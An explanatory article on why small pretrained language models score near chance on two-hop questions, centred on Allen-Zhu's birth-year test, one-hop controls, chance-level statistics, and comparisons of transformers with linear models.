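# Two-hop reasoning failures in language models: why small pretrained models guess on simple compositional questions

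## What a two-hop question is and what it means to score at chance

Answering a two-hop question requires joining two facts. Researchers put such questions to language models, which are programs that learn from large amounts of text to predict what comes next. They do this because joining two facts is about the smallest piece of reasoning that a test can separate from memory. Small models often fail at it. *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes models that correctly store that A leads to B and that B leads to C, but still often cannot get from A to C.

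Suppose the prompt, the text that a model receives, contains two sentences, "Ann was born in the same year as Bob" and "Bob was born in 1987." "When was Ann born?" is then a two-hop question, because answering it requires both facts. Ann is the entity asked about, and her birth year is the attribute wanted. Bob is the bridge entity, the person whom both facts mention but the question does not. The first sentence is a link statement, since it ties Ann's birth year to Bob's without giving either. "When was Bob born?" is a one-hop question, because a single fact answers it.

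The two facts don't have to concern the same attribute. *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues, 2024) uses the example of the mother of the singer of "Superstition", where the bridge entity is Stevie Wonder and the answer is Lula. The paper writes such a question as a nested function, r₂(r₁(e₁)), where e₁ is the song, r₁ maps a song to its singer, and r₂ maps a person to that person's mother. The inner function has to be evaluated first because its output, Stevie Wonder, is the input to r₂.

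*Towards AI-Complete Question Answering* (Weston, Bordes and colleagues, 2015) introduced twenty toy tasks, known as bAbI, that each test one skill. Task 1 questions need one supporting fact, and Task 2 questions need two. For example, if John is in the playground and John picked up the football, where is the football? Small pretrained models still scored under 37% on such two-fact questions in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2025), which equates that score with random guessing. Press and colleagues gave the failure its usual name, the compositionality gap, in 2022, after testing the GPT-3 models of the time on questions about celebrities and encyclopedic facts. *How Do Language Models Compose Functions?* (Khandelwal and Pavlick, 2025) defines the gap as the share of combined questions a model gets wrong, among those where it answers every individual hop correctly. On four tasks,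 the gap was 72% for the smallest Llama 3 model, 39% for the largest, and 18% for o4-mini, a model that reasons at length before it answers. These models have since been superseded, but the definition is still used.

### The parts of a model that matter here

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed list called its vocabulary. Its parameters are the numbers that training adjusts. Researchers usually give a model's size together with the amount of text it was trained on, so 1.3B/100B means 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, and 8B/1T means 8 billion parameters and 1 trillion training tokens.

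Most of the experiments use transformers, the standard architecture for large language models according to *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2025). A transformer is a stack of layers. It keeps a long list of numbers for each token, called a representation, and each layer revises this list and passes it to the next. The attention part of a layer brings in information from other tokens by taking a weighted average over them, with weights that depend on what the tokens are. In an example from Rose-Hulman's teaching slides (2024), the representation of "it" at layer 6 draws heavily on that of "animal" at layer 5, because "it" refers to the animal.

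A transformer could answer the question about Ann in two steps. In one layer, attention brings "Bob" to the position where the answer is due. In a later layer, attention uses "Bob" to find 1987. The steps must happen in this order because, within a single pass, information only moves from earlier layers to later ones. Models probably don't fail for lack of layers, at least when the facts are in the prompt. The models in *Physics of Language Models* (Allen-Zhu, 2026), the sequel to the 2025 paper of the same name, have 24 layers at 1.3 billion parameters and 32 at 8 billion.

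A base model is a model that has gone through pretraining, the long first stage of next-token prediction, but not instruction tuning or reinforcement learning. Allen-Zhu tests base models because later training adds its own data and objectives, which would make it hard to tell what pretraining had achieved. Base models continue text and have not been trained to follow requests, so testers tend to give them an unfinished sentence, such as "Ann was born in the year of", and read the next few tokens.

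### Where the facts are, and whether the steps are written out

This research makes two distinctions that are easy to confuse. The first is where the model gets the facts. In-context facts are in the prompt, while stored facts are ones the model learned in training and holds in its parameters, or weights. The second is whether the model writes out its intermediate steps before answering, as in chain of thought, or gives only the answer, as in latent reasoning.

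Questions about either kind of fact can be answered in either way. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) trained models to store facts about invented people. For example, a man called Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing.

| | Latent reasoning | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| In-context facts | The prompt gives the link between Ann and Bob, and Bob's year. The model continues at once with "1987". | From the same prompt, the model first writes that Ann shares Bob's year and that Bob's year is 1987, then answers. |
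| Stored facts | The prompt only asks for the birthplace of Russ's spouse. The model answers "Showing" and nothing else. | From the same question, the model first writes that Russ is married to Hay, then that Hay comes from Showing. |

The task in the right column differs from the one in the left. Once the model has written "Hay", the name is in its context, and only a one-hop question about Hay remains. Allen-Zhu left chain of thought out of the 2025 tests of reasoning depth because written steps reduce a question of any number of hops to simple one-hop recall. When the facts are stored in the weights, writing the steps also copies those facts into the context. Allen-Zhu regards reasoning over text in the context as easier than reasoning over facts in the weights.

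The difference can be very large. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?* (2024), when GPT-4o could recall the individual facts, it combined them correctly 92.8% of the time with chain of thought and 7.6% of the time without. So the claim that a model cannot do two-hop reasoning is incomplete unless it includes where the facts were and whether the model could write out its reasoning.

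Testers have two ways to make a model answer without first writing out its reasoning. Balesni and colleagues instruct the model to answer directly, with no other text before or after. For a base model, testers use an unfinished sentence ending in "was born in the year of", because the natural continuation is a year.

### Why a failure needs a one-hop control

If a model gets Ann's year wrong, it may have failed to combine the two facts, or it may never have picked up Bob's year. A one-hop control, which tests each fact separately, distinguishes these cases.

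The control is simple for in-context facts, because the tester knows the fact is there and only has to check that the model can read it back. It is harder for stored facts. Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) point out in *Composition Collapse* that one correct answer does not show that a model has stable access to a fact, since it may fail when the same fact is worded differently. In their control, the model must therefore first answer several paraphrases of each underlying question consistently and correctly, then answer each sub-question of the joined question on its own. They count a failure to combine only when the model passes both stages and still gets the joined question wrong.

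The stricter control's paraphrase stage rejected 15% to 44% of the cases that had passed the sub-question stage. An ordinary control would have accepted these cases. Base models did worst. Three of them, with 7 to 8 billion parameters, gave stable answers to fewer than 15% of the single facts. If each fact is stable with probability 0.15, and the facts are independent, both facts in a pair are stable about 2% of the time (0.15² ≈ 0.02). Fewer than five cases survived at any chain length, too few for Yu and colleagues to analyze. This is a strong reason to put the facts in the prompt when testing a small base model, as the birth-year test in the next section does.

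Another control removes questions that only appear to need two facts. In *Do Language Models Reason Across Languages?*, Meng, Mohammed and Monz (2026) gave models two documents per question and discarded every question that the models could answer with one of the documents missing. They then asked Gemma 3, an instruction-tuned model with 27 billion parameters, the sub-questions separately. In up to 18% of its wrong answers to the joined question, the model had answered both sub-questions correctly and failed only to combine them.

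The reverse also happened. In some language settings, up to a third of the correct joined answers came with a wrong answer to the first sub-question. The model had apparently used the bridging document, since removing words from that document lowered the probability of the correct answer, but it could not name the bridge entity when asked. A one-hop control is therefore good evidence of what a model can retrieve but poor evidence of how it reached a correct answer.

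### The chance level

A random guess among k candidate answers is right with probability 1/k. This chance level is 50% with two candidates, 33.3% with three, and 20% with five. Allen-Zhu uses three stated birth years in the two-hop test because with two, a random guess would be right half the time.

A model that guesses at random won't always score exactly at the chance level. If p is the chance level, the standard deviation of its score over n questions is √(p(1 − p)/n). With p = 1/3 and the 1,000 questions that Allen-Zhu asks at each setting, this is 1.5 percentage points. Random guessing will therefore score between about 30% and 36% in 95% of tests, so a score of 35% is not evidence that a model is doing better than guessing.

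A score above chance also flatters a model unless one subtracts the lucky guesses. Imagine a model that follows the link on a fraction a of the questions and picks at random among the candidates on the rest. Its expected score is

s = a + (1 − a)/k.

With three candidates, a score of 50% gives a = 1/4, so the model joins the facts on a quarter of the questions, although it answers half of them correctly.

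A model that guesses at this level has still learned something about the task. A program that picked tokens at random from a vocabulary of 32,000, the size that Allen-Zhu's smaller models use, would hit a given token 0.003% of the time, and would hit a given year even less often if the year takes several tokens. The larger models have a vocabulary of 128,256 tokens. A program that picked a year at random from the test's sixty-year range would score 1.7%. To reach 33.3%, a model has to give a year that appears in the prompt. It has therefore identified what kind of answer the question needs and where such answers are in the text, but it has not used the link between Ann and Bob. Guo, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *How Do LLMs Perform Two-Hop Reasoning in Context?*, found that a small transformer has to learn even this sort of guessing, by telling the possible answers apart from the bridge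 entities.

A model can also score at chance without picking at random. If the tester pairs the people at random, any rule that ignores the link statements and names one of the three years, such as always repeating the first or last year in the prompt, has an expected score of 33.3%. Telling these rules apart requires examining the individual answers or looking inside the model.

When a question relies on stored facts, the prompt doesn't list candidate answers, and chance can be far lower than a third. In *Multi-Hop Knowledge Composition is Bound by Pretraining Exposure* (2026), GPT-2 models with 124 to 774 million parameters correctly answered 93% to 94% of one-hop questions but 1% of two-hop questions, which counts as chance. Balesni and colleagues test for chance performance without a list by comparing the probability the model gives to the correct answers with the probability it gives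 to answers drawn at random from other questions in the test. If the two match, the model may have learned, for example, that the answer is a city, but not which city.

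## The birth-year test on models of 1.3 billion parameters

Allen-Zhu designed the birth-year test for the 2025 *Physics of Language Models* paper, which compared language model architectures at 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion training tokens, a common scale for academic research. He needed a simple test of whether the models could use information in the prompt. Needle-in-a-haystack tests, where a model has to repeat a "magic number" from somewhere in a long text, were too easy. BABILong, which scatters the bAbI stories through long irrelevant passages, was so hard that most models' scores were indistinguishable. Allen-Zhu designed the birth-year test to be harder than the first and easier than the second, and chose birth years because they are common in Wikipedia and so in the text that models learn from.

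### The prompt

The two-hop prompt consists of an instruction, three birth-year statements, three link statements, and a question. The example below uses invented names and a paraphrased instruction, but the other sentences follow Allen-Zhu's wording.

```
You will answer questions about when people were born. The text
gives some birth years outright. For other people, it only names
someone born in the same year.

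In one example of the birth-year test, Marta Elise Corbin was born in 1971, Devon Hale Whitlock in 1996, and Ingrid Paz Sorrell in 1958. Tobias Wren Okafor was born in the same year as Devon Hale Whitlock, Lucia Fern Abbott in the same year as Ingrid Paz Sorrell, and Samuel Reed Novak in the same year as Marta Elise Corbin.

Answer me: Tobias Wren Okafor was born in the year of
```

The correct continuation is 1996. To find it, a model has to connect Tobias to Devon, the bridge entity, and then Devon to the year.

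For each prompt, a program combines random first, middle, and last names, and draws birth years uniformly from 1950 to 2009. It then pairs the three new people with the original three at random, one to one. The people don't exist, so a model cannot have learned their birth years in training. Longer versions insert the six statements at random points in L tokens of Wikipedia text. Without this filler (L = 0), the statements and question take up about 100 tokens.

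The birth years always come before the links. Allen-Zhu chose this order to make the task easier, and it should help a transformer because each token can only draw on the tokens before it. When the model reads that Tobias was born in the same year as Devon, Devon's year is already in the text, so the model could work out that Tobias was born in 1996 before the question arrives. If the links came first, the model would have to do more of this computation later.

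Because the pairing is random, a rule that ignores the links, such as always giving the first year, is right exactly one third of the time. Three people can pair with three others in 3! = 6 equally likely ways. Two of these pair Tobias with Marta, two with Devon, and two with Ingrid.

This calculation assumes that the three years differ, which Allen-Zhu's 2026 sequel guarantees. The 2025 description says only that the draws are uniform. If they were also independent, a wrong person's year would match the correct one by coincidence one time in sixty, and the expected score of such a rule would be

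1/3 + (2/3)(1/60) ≈ 34.4%.

Some bad strategies would score far below chance. In the sequel, the question is always about the first of the three new people. A model that always followed the last link statement, the one nearest the question, would get every answer wrong, because the pairing is one-to-one and Samuel never shares a partner with Tobias. A score near one third is therefore evidence that the model neither uses the right link reliably nor follows the last one consistently.

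### Training and scores

Allen-Zhu trained the models from scratch on about 100 billion tokens from FineWeb-Edu or SlimPajama, two public text collections. Each training step used 48 windows of 4,096 tokens, and a run lasted 510,000 steps. All architectures received the same data in the same order, so that differences in their scores would not come from the training data.

The transformers included Llama-style models with and without the usual encoding of token positions. The others, GLA, Mamba2, and GDN, were linear models, which compress their input into a fixed-size memory instead of attending to every earlier token. Allen-Zhu also tested versions with Canon layers, which the paper proposes. These layers mix each token's representation with those of the three tokens before it.

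Every model scored between 30% and 36% on the two-hop test, even with no filler. Neither full attention nor Canon layers made a clear difference. The transformers could attend to every token of the prompt, so limited memory cannot explain their failure.

The top score, 36%, is weak evidence of any skill. Under the formula for lucky guesses in the previous section, it would mean the model followed the link on 4% of the questions. Even that may be too high, because Allen-Zhu trained each model at two or three learning rates and reported the best score on each task. Picking the best of several noisy scores raises the result. If three independent runs all guessed on 1,000 questions, the number used in the sequel, the best of the three would average about 34.6%.

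The one-hop version gives the birth years of five people and asks for one of them with the same unfinished sentence, so guessing would score 20%. The architectures differed on this version, which they would not have done if every model were guessing. Transformers beat linear models even with 500 tokens of filler or less, and models with little or no position encoding handled longer filler better. In Allen-Zhu's sequel, which used at least ten times as much training text, every model scored above 99% on the one-hop questions without filler.

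This makes the one-hop test a useful but imperfect control. It shows that the wording of the question does not generally stop models from answering and that they can pick the right person out of several. But its prompts have no link statements, which might themselves interfere with retrieval. A closer control would keep the two-hop prompt but ask for Devon's birth year instead of Tobias's.

BABILong's second task, qa2, also tests two-hop reasoning, using two-fact bAbI questions about where an object is. This is the task on which the models scored below 37%, as mentioned in the previous section, even when Allen-Zhu removed all the irrelevant text. The failure is therefore not limited to birth years or the phrase "the same year as". The chance level is less certain here because the number of places in a bAbI story varies, so a score of 37% could reflect a little real skill or a simple rule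 about which place to name.

### Could the prompt be the problem?

Allen-Zhu concludes that all models at this scale fail at two-hop reasoning. The scores clearly show that the models don't reliably use the links when they answer this prompt. It is harder to show that they can't, since they might do so with a different prompt.

The test is meant to measure latent reasoning, so it gives the models no room for chain of thought, which would reduce the problem to a one-hop question of the kind they handle better. A model that fails the test might still solve the problem in writing, so the conclusion applies only to latent reasoning.

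A simple problem with the wording of the unfinished sentence is unlikely to explain the models' poor two-hop accuracy. The one-hop results count against that explanation, since the sentence is the same there. In the 2026 study, Allen-Zhu also tried other question wordings and answer formats, and replaced birth years with cities, college names, and full birth dates. Two-hop accuracy stayed near chance throughout. The scoring was fairly lenient too, since a model could write up to ten tokens and was marked correct if the right year appeared anywhere among them. However, the study gives no separate scores for these variants, so it can't show how much each change helped or hurt, and its models had more training than the 1.3B/100B ones.

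A more serious concern is that neither study put solved birth-year questions in the prompt. The instruction explains the link statements, but a few solved questions might guide a base model better by showing it what sort of continuation to produce.

The BABILong result partly answers this. Its few-shot prompts include solved examples, and Allen-Zhu replaced the default examples with improved ones before testing. The models still scored near chance on qa2. This suggests that examples alone would not fix the models' failure on the birth-year test, although the only direct check would be to add solved birth-year questions to the prompt and retest the same models.

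### What public base models do

Other researchers have tested public base models on similar problems, with mixed results. Jin, Deng and Wang (*Transformers Stop Thinking Too Early, and a Tiny LoRA Fixes It*, 2026) gave thirteen such models short programs to read. A program might contain the lines `D = pear`, `M = lamp`, and `R = coin`, then `T = M`, `L = R`, and `S = D`, and finally `print(T)`. The answer is lamp. The program has the same structure as the birth-year prompt, with three values, three links, and a question about one of the new names. Guessing among the three values would again be right one third of the time.

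Jin and colleagues measured each model's reach, the longest chain it could follow with at least 80% accuracy. The example above has chains of two lines, counting the line that gives the value. Reach ranged from 1.4 to 3.6 lines. The median was 2.2, so at least seven of the thirteen models could answer the two-hop version at least 80% of the time.

Even the weakest model probably beat chance. Fractional reaches come from interpolating linearly between the scores at neighboring lengths. If a model scores 100% on one-line chains and its interpolated score falls to 80% at a length of 1.4, it loses 20 points over 0.4 of a line, so it would score about 50% on two-line chains. If it scored lower on one-line chains, the decline would be less steep and its score on two-line chains would be higher.

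The thirteen models included Qwen3 with 0.6 billion parameters and Llama 3.2 with 1 billion, both smaller than the birth-year models. So 1.3 billion parameters are enough for a two-hop question. The amount and kind of training text are more likely to explain the birth-year models' failures. Llama 3.1 8B, another of the thirteen, was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, 150 times as many as the birth-year models. Allen-Zhu also attributes failures at complex reasoning mainly to training data rather than architecture.

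However, the program test is easier than the birth-year test in some ways. Its variable names are single letters, while the people in the birth-year test have three-part names. Jin and colleagues also scored this comparison by checking which of the three possible values the model rated highest, so a model could be marked right even if it would not have written any of them. Accuracy also fell quickly as the chains got longer, with Qwen3-8B scoring 83.5% on three-line chains, 54% on four, and 41.5% on five. After correcting for lucky guesses, those scores are roughly 75%, 31%, and 12%.

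Public models did worse on two-hop problems in English. Guo and colleagues wrote six templates, without worked examples, on topics such as family relations, geography, and biology. In one, the prompt gives a species' genus and that genus's family, and the model has to name the species' family. Llama 2 7B could answer when the prompt contained only the relevant pair of facts. When the researchers added one distractor, a second pair of facts about other things, the probability the model gave to the right answer fell by half on every topic, as one would expect if it were guessing between two candidates.

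Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 7B, and Qwen2.5 7B behaved similarly with one distractor. With more distractors, Llama 3.1 and Qwen2.5 gave the right answer more probability, while OLMo gave it less. Guessing between stated candidates therefore also occurs in models that are much larger than Allen-Zhu's and were trained by other laboratories.

Training on code may explain some of the gap between programs and English. *Code Pretraining Improves Entity Tracking Abilities of Language Models* (2024) tested whether models could track a changing situation. Llama 2 7B was right 65.5% of the time when the entity had not changed, but only 5.0% of the time after one change, when it had to combine the initial state with an update. Two DeepSeek base models of the same size, one specialized in code and the other in mathematics, scored 57.5% and 60.3% after one change.

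The comparison can't isolate the effect of code, because the DeepSeek models differ from Llama 2 in other ways. Llama 2's score is well below the random baseline of 17.9%, which suggests a systematic mistake, perhaps reporting the initial state and ignoring the change. In the birth-year test, by contrast, a model that ignores the links scores at chance. The same weakness can therefore lead to quite different scores, depending on how the test is built.

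### Which objection survives

For the public models, a lack of worked examples doesn't seem to explain the failures. Jin and colleagues found that solved demonstrations improved the format of the answers but did little to extend what the models could do. The objection still holds in a broader form, because a model's direct answers may be a poor guide to what its weights can do.

The evidence comes from a small modification called a LoRA, a set of added parameters that researchers train while leaving the model's own parameters unchanged. Jin and colleagues inserted one at a single layer, where it changes each token's representation h to

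sh + BAh.

Here s is a single number, A reduces the representation to eight numbers, and B expands these back to full length. In Qwen3-8B, whose representations have 4,096 numbers, they add 2 × 8 × 4,096 + 1 = 65,537 parameters, less than 0.01% of the model. On programs with two chains, accuracy on chains of 24 lines rose from 15.5% to 99%. A separate LoRA, trained on questions of two to five hops about fictional entities, raised the same model's score on such questions from 41.2% to 97.4%.

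This LoRA acts on each token separately and can't carry information from one token to another. The model's original attention layers have to do that, so they must already be able to follow links. This is evidence against the objection that training a LoRA, unlike finding a better prompt, simply teaches the task. The LoRA also helped more after more pretraining. With the same LoRA training, an OLMo model reached 10.2 lines after 84 billion tokens of pretraining and 23.7 lines after 336 billion. Without a LoRA, it stayed below two lines at both points.

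The OLMo checkpoint trained on 84 billion tokens is the closest comparison to the birth-year models, which were trained on about 100 billion. It could not reliably answer even a two-hop question when asked directly, but after a small adjustment it could follow ten lines. Guo and colleagues also found that after fine-tuning on 1,000 prompts with one distractor each, Llama 2 7B answered two-hop questions correctly, even with four distractors.

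These results seem at odds with Allen-Zhu's view that it is hard to teach a model basic reasoning after pretraining. The 2026 paper cites earlier experiments in which LoRA failed to teach models to correct their own math mistakes, and explains that a new skill requires larger changes to the parameters. If that is right, the success of such a small LoRA on chains suggests that most of the skill was already there.

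The LoRA results make "cannot" too strong a word, but they don't settle whether the birth-year models can follow the link, because those models had different training data and Jin and colleagues had to train a LoRA for each task format. The birth-year scores support the narrower claim that models at 1.3B/100B don't follow the link when asked directly.

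## The same test at 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens

The 1.3B/100B models were trained on little text by current standards, so more text and more parameters might have fixed their failure. In the 2026 study, almost every model again scored close to 33.3% on the two-hop birth-year questions, although Allen-Zhu had expected 8 billion parameters and a trillion tokens to be more than enough. Only the 8B Transformers did better. They scored about 50% when the prompt had no filler, but lost most of that advantage when it had 500 tokens of filler.

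### The 64 runs

Allen-Zhu trained 64 models from scratch, with 1.3, 3, or 8 billion parameters. Sixteen were Llama-style Transformers, half of them with Canon layers. The other 48 were linear models, which used Mamba2, GLA5 (an improved GLA), or GDN2 (an improved GDN), with and without extra Canon layers. The eight designs at three sizes made 24 configurations, each trained on 1 trillion tokens. Four more runs trained 1.3B Transformers on 2 trillion tokens.

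The text came from the high-quality part of Nemotron-CC, a web collection that Nvidia filtered and partly rewrote with language models. When Nvidia trained 8-billion-parameter models on a trillion tokens, the one trained on this text averaged 60.1% on ten standard benchmarks, while one trained on FineWeb-Edu, which Allen-Zhu had used for some of the 2025 models, averaged 53.2%. The new models therefore probably had more and better training text.

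Poor training probably doesn't explain the two-hop scores. Allen-Zhu's plain 8B Llama averaged about 62.6% on the same ten benchmarks, more than Nvidia's model. The version with Canon layers averaged about 63.6%, slightly more than Llama 3.1 8B, which was trained on about 15 times as many tokens.

Because an 8B run cost roughly $100,000, Allen-Zhu did not repeat runs with different random seeds. Each configuration instead had two or three runs at different learning rates, which set how far each training step moves the parameters. The summary scores use the best run for each task and filler length.

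### One-hop recall

At each length of filler, the models answered 1,000 questions by greedy decoding, which means always writing the most probable next token. Without filler, all 24 configurations scored between 99.1% and 100% on the one-hop questions. With filler, the linear models fell behind. These are the one-hop scores at 8 billion parameters:

| Tokens of filler | Transformers | Linear models |
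|---|---|---|
| 0 | at least 99.1% | at least 99.1% |
| 500 | at least 99.5% | 94.9% to 98.2% |
| 2,000 | above 97% | at most 68.2% |
| 4,000 | 94.6% with Canon layers | at most 50.2% |

Smaller linear models declined sooner. One with 1.3 billion parameters scored 72.5% with 500 tokens of filler, while the Transformers of that size still scored at least 99.5%.

The one-hop test is a flawed control because its question is always about the first of the five people. A model that always repeated the first year in the prompt would score 100% on it and 33.3% on the two-hop test. A model that can't look anyone up could therefore produce the pattern that most of these models show.

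Models that never trained on the test are unlikely to follow this rule. The 8B Llama also averaged 64.7% on a set of tests that mostly ask questions about a supplied passage, and it could hardly have scored that well by repeating whatever came first. Still, asking about the other four people would be an easy check, and Allen-Zhu has published the program that generates the questions.

### How far from chance the two-hop scores are

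Without filler, 22 of the 24 configurations scored within 5 percentage points of 33.3% on the two-hop test, even at their best learning rates. So at 1.3 billion parameters, training on ten times as much text made no clear difference.

"Within 5 points" is a looser description than "at chance". The standard error of a guesser's score over 1,000 questions is 1.5 points, so a score of 38.3%, at the top of the range, would be more than three standard errors too high. A guesser would do that well roughly once in 2,000 tests. The 22 configurations comprise 56 runs, and the chance that even one of 56 guessers would reach 38.3% is about 3%. A model that did score 38.3% would probably have some skill, though not much. After correcting for lucky guesses, it would be following the link on

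(0.383 − 0.333)/(1 − 0.333) ≈ 7.5%

of the questions. The scores therefore rule out all but a slight ability to follow the link on this prompt, and they are compatible with none.

As in the 2025 study, taking the best learning rate raises scores near chance. Yauney and Mimno (2024), in *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning*, give a formula for the effect. If t guessers each answer n questions, the expected score of the best one is

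(1/n) Σ c [F(c)ᵗ − F(c − 1)ᵗ],

where the sum runs over c from 0 to n, and F(c) is the probability that a single guesser gets at most c answers right. The expression in brackets is the probability that the best guesser gets exactly c right.

For three-way guessing on 1,000 questions, the best of two guessers averages about 34.2%. The linear models with 1.3 and 3 billion parameters had three runs each, so their reported scores would average about 1.3 points too high if every run were guessing. Small tests inflate scores much more. Yauney and Mimno calculate that the best of ten guessers averages 57.5% on 100 two-choice questions. With 1,000 questions, reaching the same score would take more than 10,000 guessers.

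The 8B Transformers clearly beat guessing on the prompt without filler. Their 50% score is about 11 standard errors above chance, too far to be sampling error, and choosing the better of two guessing runs adds less than one point. So when Allen-Zhu writes that no model "reliably" beats guessing, "reliably" must refer to how well the result holds up when the conditions change.

The precision of the 50% score depends on more than the number of questions. *Signal and Noise* (2025) lists other sources of variation in a model's score, including the random initial parameters, the order of the training data, and the point at which training stops. In Allen-Zhu's runs, scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge and problem solving, moved by 2 to 3 points between consecutive saved checkpoints. Such variation could matter a good deal for a model that has partly learned a skill, though not much for one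 that only guesses, since it will average one third whatever its seed. The 8B Transformers with and without Canon layers both scored about 50%, which makes a fluke less likely, but another seed might have given 45% or 55%.

The cause of the improvement at 8 billion parameters is also unclear, because size was not the only change. The 8B models had a larger vocabulary, and Allen-Zhu left out two stabilizing techniques used in training the smaller Transformers. The larger vocabulary isn't enough by itself to produce the improvement, since the 8B linear models had it too and stayed near chance.

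### Two ways to score 50%

A score of 50% could mean that a model follows the link on a quarter of the questions and guesses among the three years on the rest (0.25 + 0.75/3 = 0.50). It could also mean that the model never follows the link all the way, but rules out one wrong year on every question and chooses at random between the other two.

The second strategy still requires some use of the links, because the model has to discard a wrong year more often than it would by chance. A model that always discarded the first year in the prompt, for example, would lose the correct answer a third of the time and score (2/3)(1/2) = 1/3, no better than guessing.

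In the example prompt from the previous section, Tobias is linked to Devon, Lucia to Ingrid, and Samuel to Marta. Each of the original three people has only one partner, so the link between Samuel and Marta implies that Tobias does not share Marta's year. A model could make that inference, or it could more simply ignore the last link and confuse the first two. Either way, it would choose between Devon's year and Ingrid's.

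The first reading implies that an 8B Transformer can already join two facts but does so only some of the time, while the second implies that it can only roughly identify which links are relevant.

The individual answers might distinguish these two explanations, though the total score can't. If a model doesn't use the last link, nearly all its wrong answers will be the year of the person in the second link, here Ingrid. If it solves a quarter of the questions and guesses on the rest, its wrong answers should split about evenly between Ingrid's year and Marta's.

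An even division would leave one ambiguity, because a model might rule out a different wrong year each time. A tester could then ask every question twice, with the birth-year statements in a different order the second time. Suppose the model reliably solves a particular quarter of the questions, and its guesses on the others are independent. It would be right both times on

1/4 + (3/4)(1/9) = 1/3

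of the questions. A model that always chose independently between two remaining years would be right both times on only (1/2)² = 1/4. Over 1,000 questions, that is about 333 against 250, a difference far larger than the sampling error.

Sorting the answers by the position of the correct year could also reveal that the model's success depends on the layout of the prompt. For example, a model that was always right when Devon's birth year came last, and right 25% of the time otherwise, would also average 50%.

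Individual answers would also allow a better comparison between the 8B Transformers with and without Canon layers. With only the totals, the standard error of the difference between two scores near 50% is about 2.2 points, so a gap of 3 or 4 points could easily be chance. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), a software library for comparing models, includes tests that match the two models' answers question by question. McNemar's test, for example, uses only the questions that one model gets right and the other gets wrong. Such tests can detect smaller differences when the same questions are hard for both models.

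Anyone can collect these answers, because Allen-Zhu has released the checkpoints of all 16 Transformers and the question generator. The weights of the linear models are not public, but they aren't needed here because none of those models scored 50%.

### What 500 tokens of filler do

The 8B Transformers lost most of their two-hop advantage when the prompt included 500 tokens of Wikipedia text. They still answered at least 99.5% of the one-hop questions at that length, so they could find a stated birth year among the filler. The filler therefore seems to disrupt their ability to combine the facts.

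There is another possibility. Wikipedia text often contains years of its own, which give a guessing model more candidates. Suppose a model still follows the link on a quarter of the questions, but now guesses among six years, three of them from the filler. Its score would be

0.25 + 0.75/6 = 37.5%.

The model would have lost three quarters of its advantage over 33.3%, even though it followed the link as often as before. The same effect might explain why many configurations scored below 33.3% with longer filler. This would be easy to check by counting how many wrong answers were years from the filler.

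### Why memory and length are not the cause

Most of the models guessed even on the 100-token prompt without filler, so long inputs can't have caused the failure. Allen-Zhu trained every model on windows of at least 4,096 tokens, and the 1.3B linear models on windows of 16,384.

As in the 2025 study, limited memory can't explain the Transformers' scores. The linear models have a fixed-size memory, but it is far larger than the task requires. Each layer's memory holds 256 numbers for every dimension of the model's representations, which is 256 × 2,048 = 524,288 numbers at 1.3 billion parameters and twice as many at 8 billion. The prompt has only six statements. The one-hop prompt has five, and the same models answered it almost perfectly without filler.

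In an independent experiment, Lindqvist and Orvieto (2026, *Eliciting the Recall Capacity of Linear Attention*) tested how much such a memory can hold. They trained single linear layers to memorize random pairs of tokens and return the second when given the first. With a vocabulary of about 32,000 tokens, a layer could recall roughly one pair for every 36 numbers in its memory. Given 4,096 pairs, one type of layer recalled 3,442 and another 3,018. At the same ratio, one layer of Allen-Zhu's smallest linear models could hold more than 14,000 pairs. The capacity for birth-year statements would be lower because a three-part name takes up several tokens, but this would matter here only if it were lower by a factor of more than 2,000.

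Linear models lose track of a birth year after a few hundred tokens of filler. Lindqvist and Orvieto attribute this kind of failure largely to training. Looking back helps most with predicting the next token when that token completes a rare pair that has already appeared in the same text. Only 1.7% of tokens in a sample of FineWeb-Edu did so, which means that ordinary text gives a model little practice at looking back. Working with language models of about 340 million parameters, they repeated sentences within the training text and gave more weight to tokens that benefit from a longer context. The linear models then caught up with a normally trained Transformer on recall over long distances, with no change in the size of their memory.

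Allen-Zhu similarly says that longer training or better data might teach linear models to retrieve reliably. But better retrieval is not enough for two-hop reasoning. Among the 1.3B Transformers, the Canon version scored 93.1% on one-hop questions with 4,000 tokens of filler, compared with 39.8% for the plain version. Both were near chance on two-hop questions, even with no filler.

The wording of the unfinished sentence may explain why a model can pass the one-hop test but fail the two-hop test. In the one-hop test, "Marta Elise Corbin was born in the year of" repeats words from earlier in the prompt, and the answer is whatever followed them. In the two-hop test, nothing in the prompt exactly matches "Tobias Wren Okafor was born in the year of", and the last six words match all three birth-year statements equally well. A model that had learned only to copy what followed a matching phrase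 would therefore have to guess among the three years.

### Hybrids and benchmark scores

Hybrid models combine attention with linear layers. In two synthetic tests, *Retrievit* (2026) found that hybrids matched or exceeded Transformers at finding exact information in the prompt, although Transformers remained better at retrieving positions. Allen-Zhu also trained hybrids with several proportions of attention, outside the main set of 64 runs. Some alternated attention and linear layers, some ran the two in parallel, and some used learned gates. None became reliable at two-hop questions.

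Allen-Zhu gives no scores for these runs, so they are weaker evidence than the rest of the study. A hybrid that scored 50% without filler would presumably also count as unreliable. But the 1.3B and 3B Transformers guessed even with attention in every layer, so adding attention to a linear model of similar size was unlikely to solve the problem.

Standard benchmarks did not reveal this weakness. On MMLU, where guessing among the four answers would score 25%, the 8B Transformers scored 60.6% without Canon layers and 62.4% with them. The 8B linear models scored between 61.3% and 64.0%. The highest score came from GDN2 with Canon layers, which was near chance on the two-hop test. MMLU draws heavily on knowledge stored in a model's weights, and a model can evidently do well on it without being able to combine information from two sentences in its prompt.

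Larger models do not fail this way. *ImplicitHop* (Detkov, Karish and colleagues, 2026) gave DeepSeek, Kimi, and Nemotron models chains of facts that used invented names, with written reasoning turned off. Each prompt also contained 16 distractor chains with the same kinds of relations, so picking a chain at random would be right about 6% of the time. All three models answered every two-hop question correctly.

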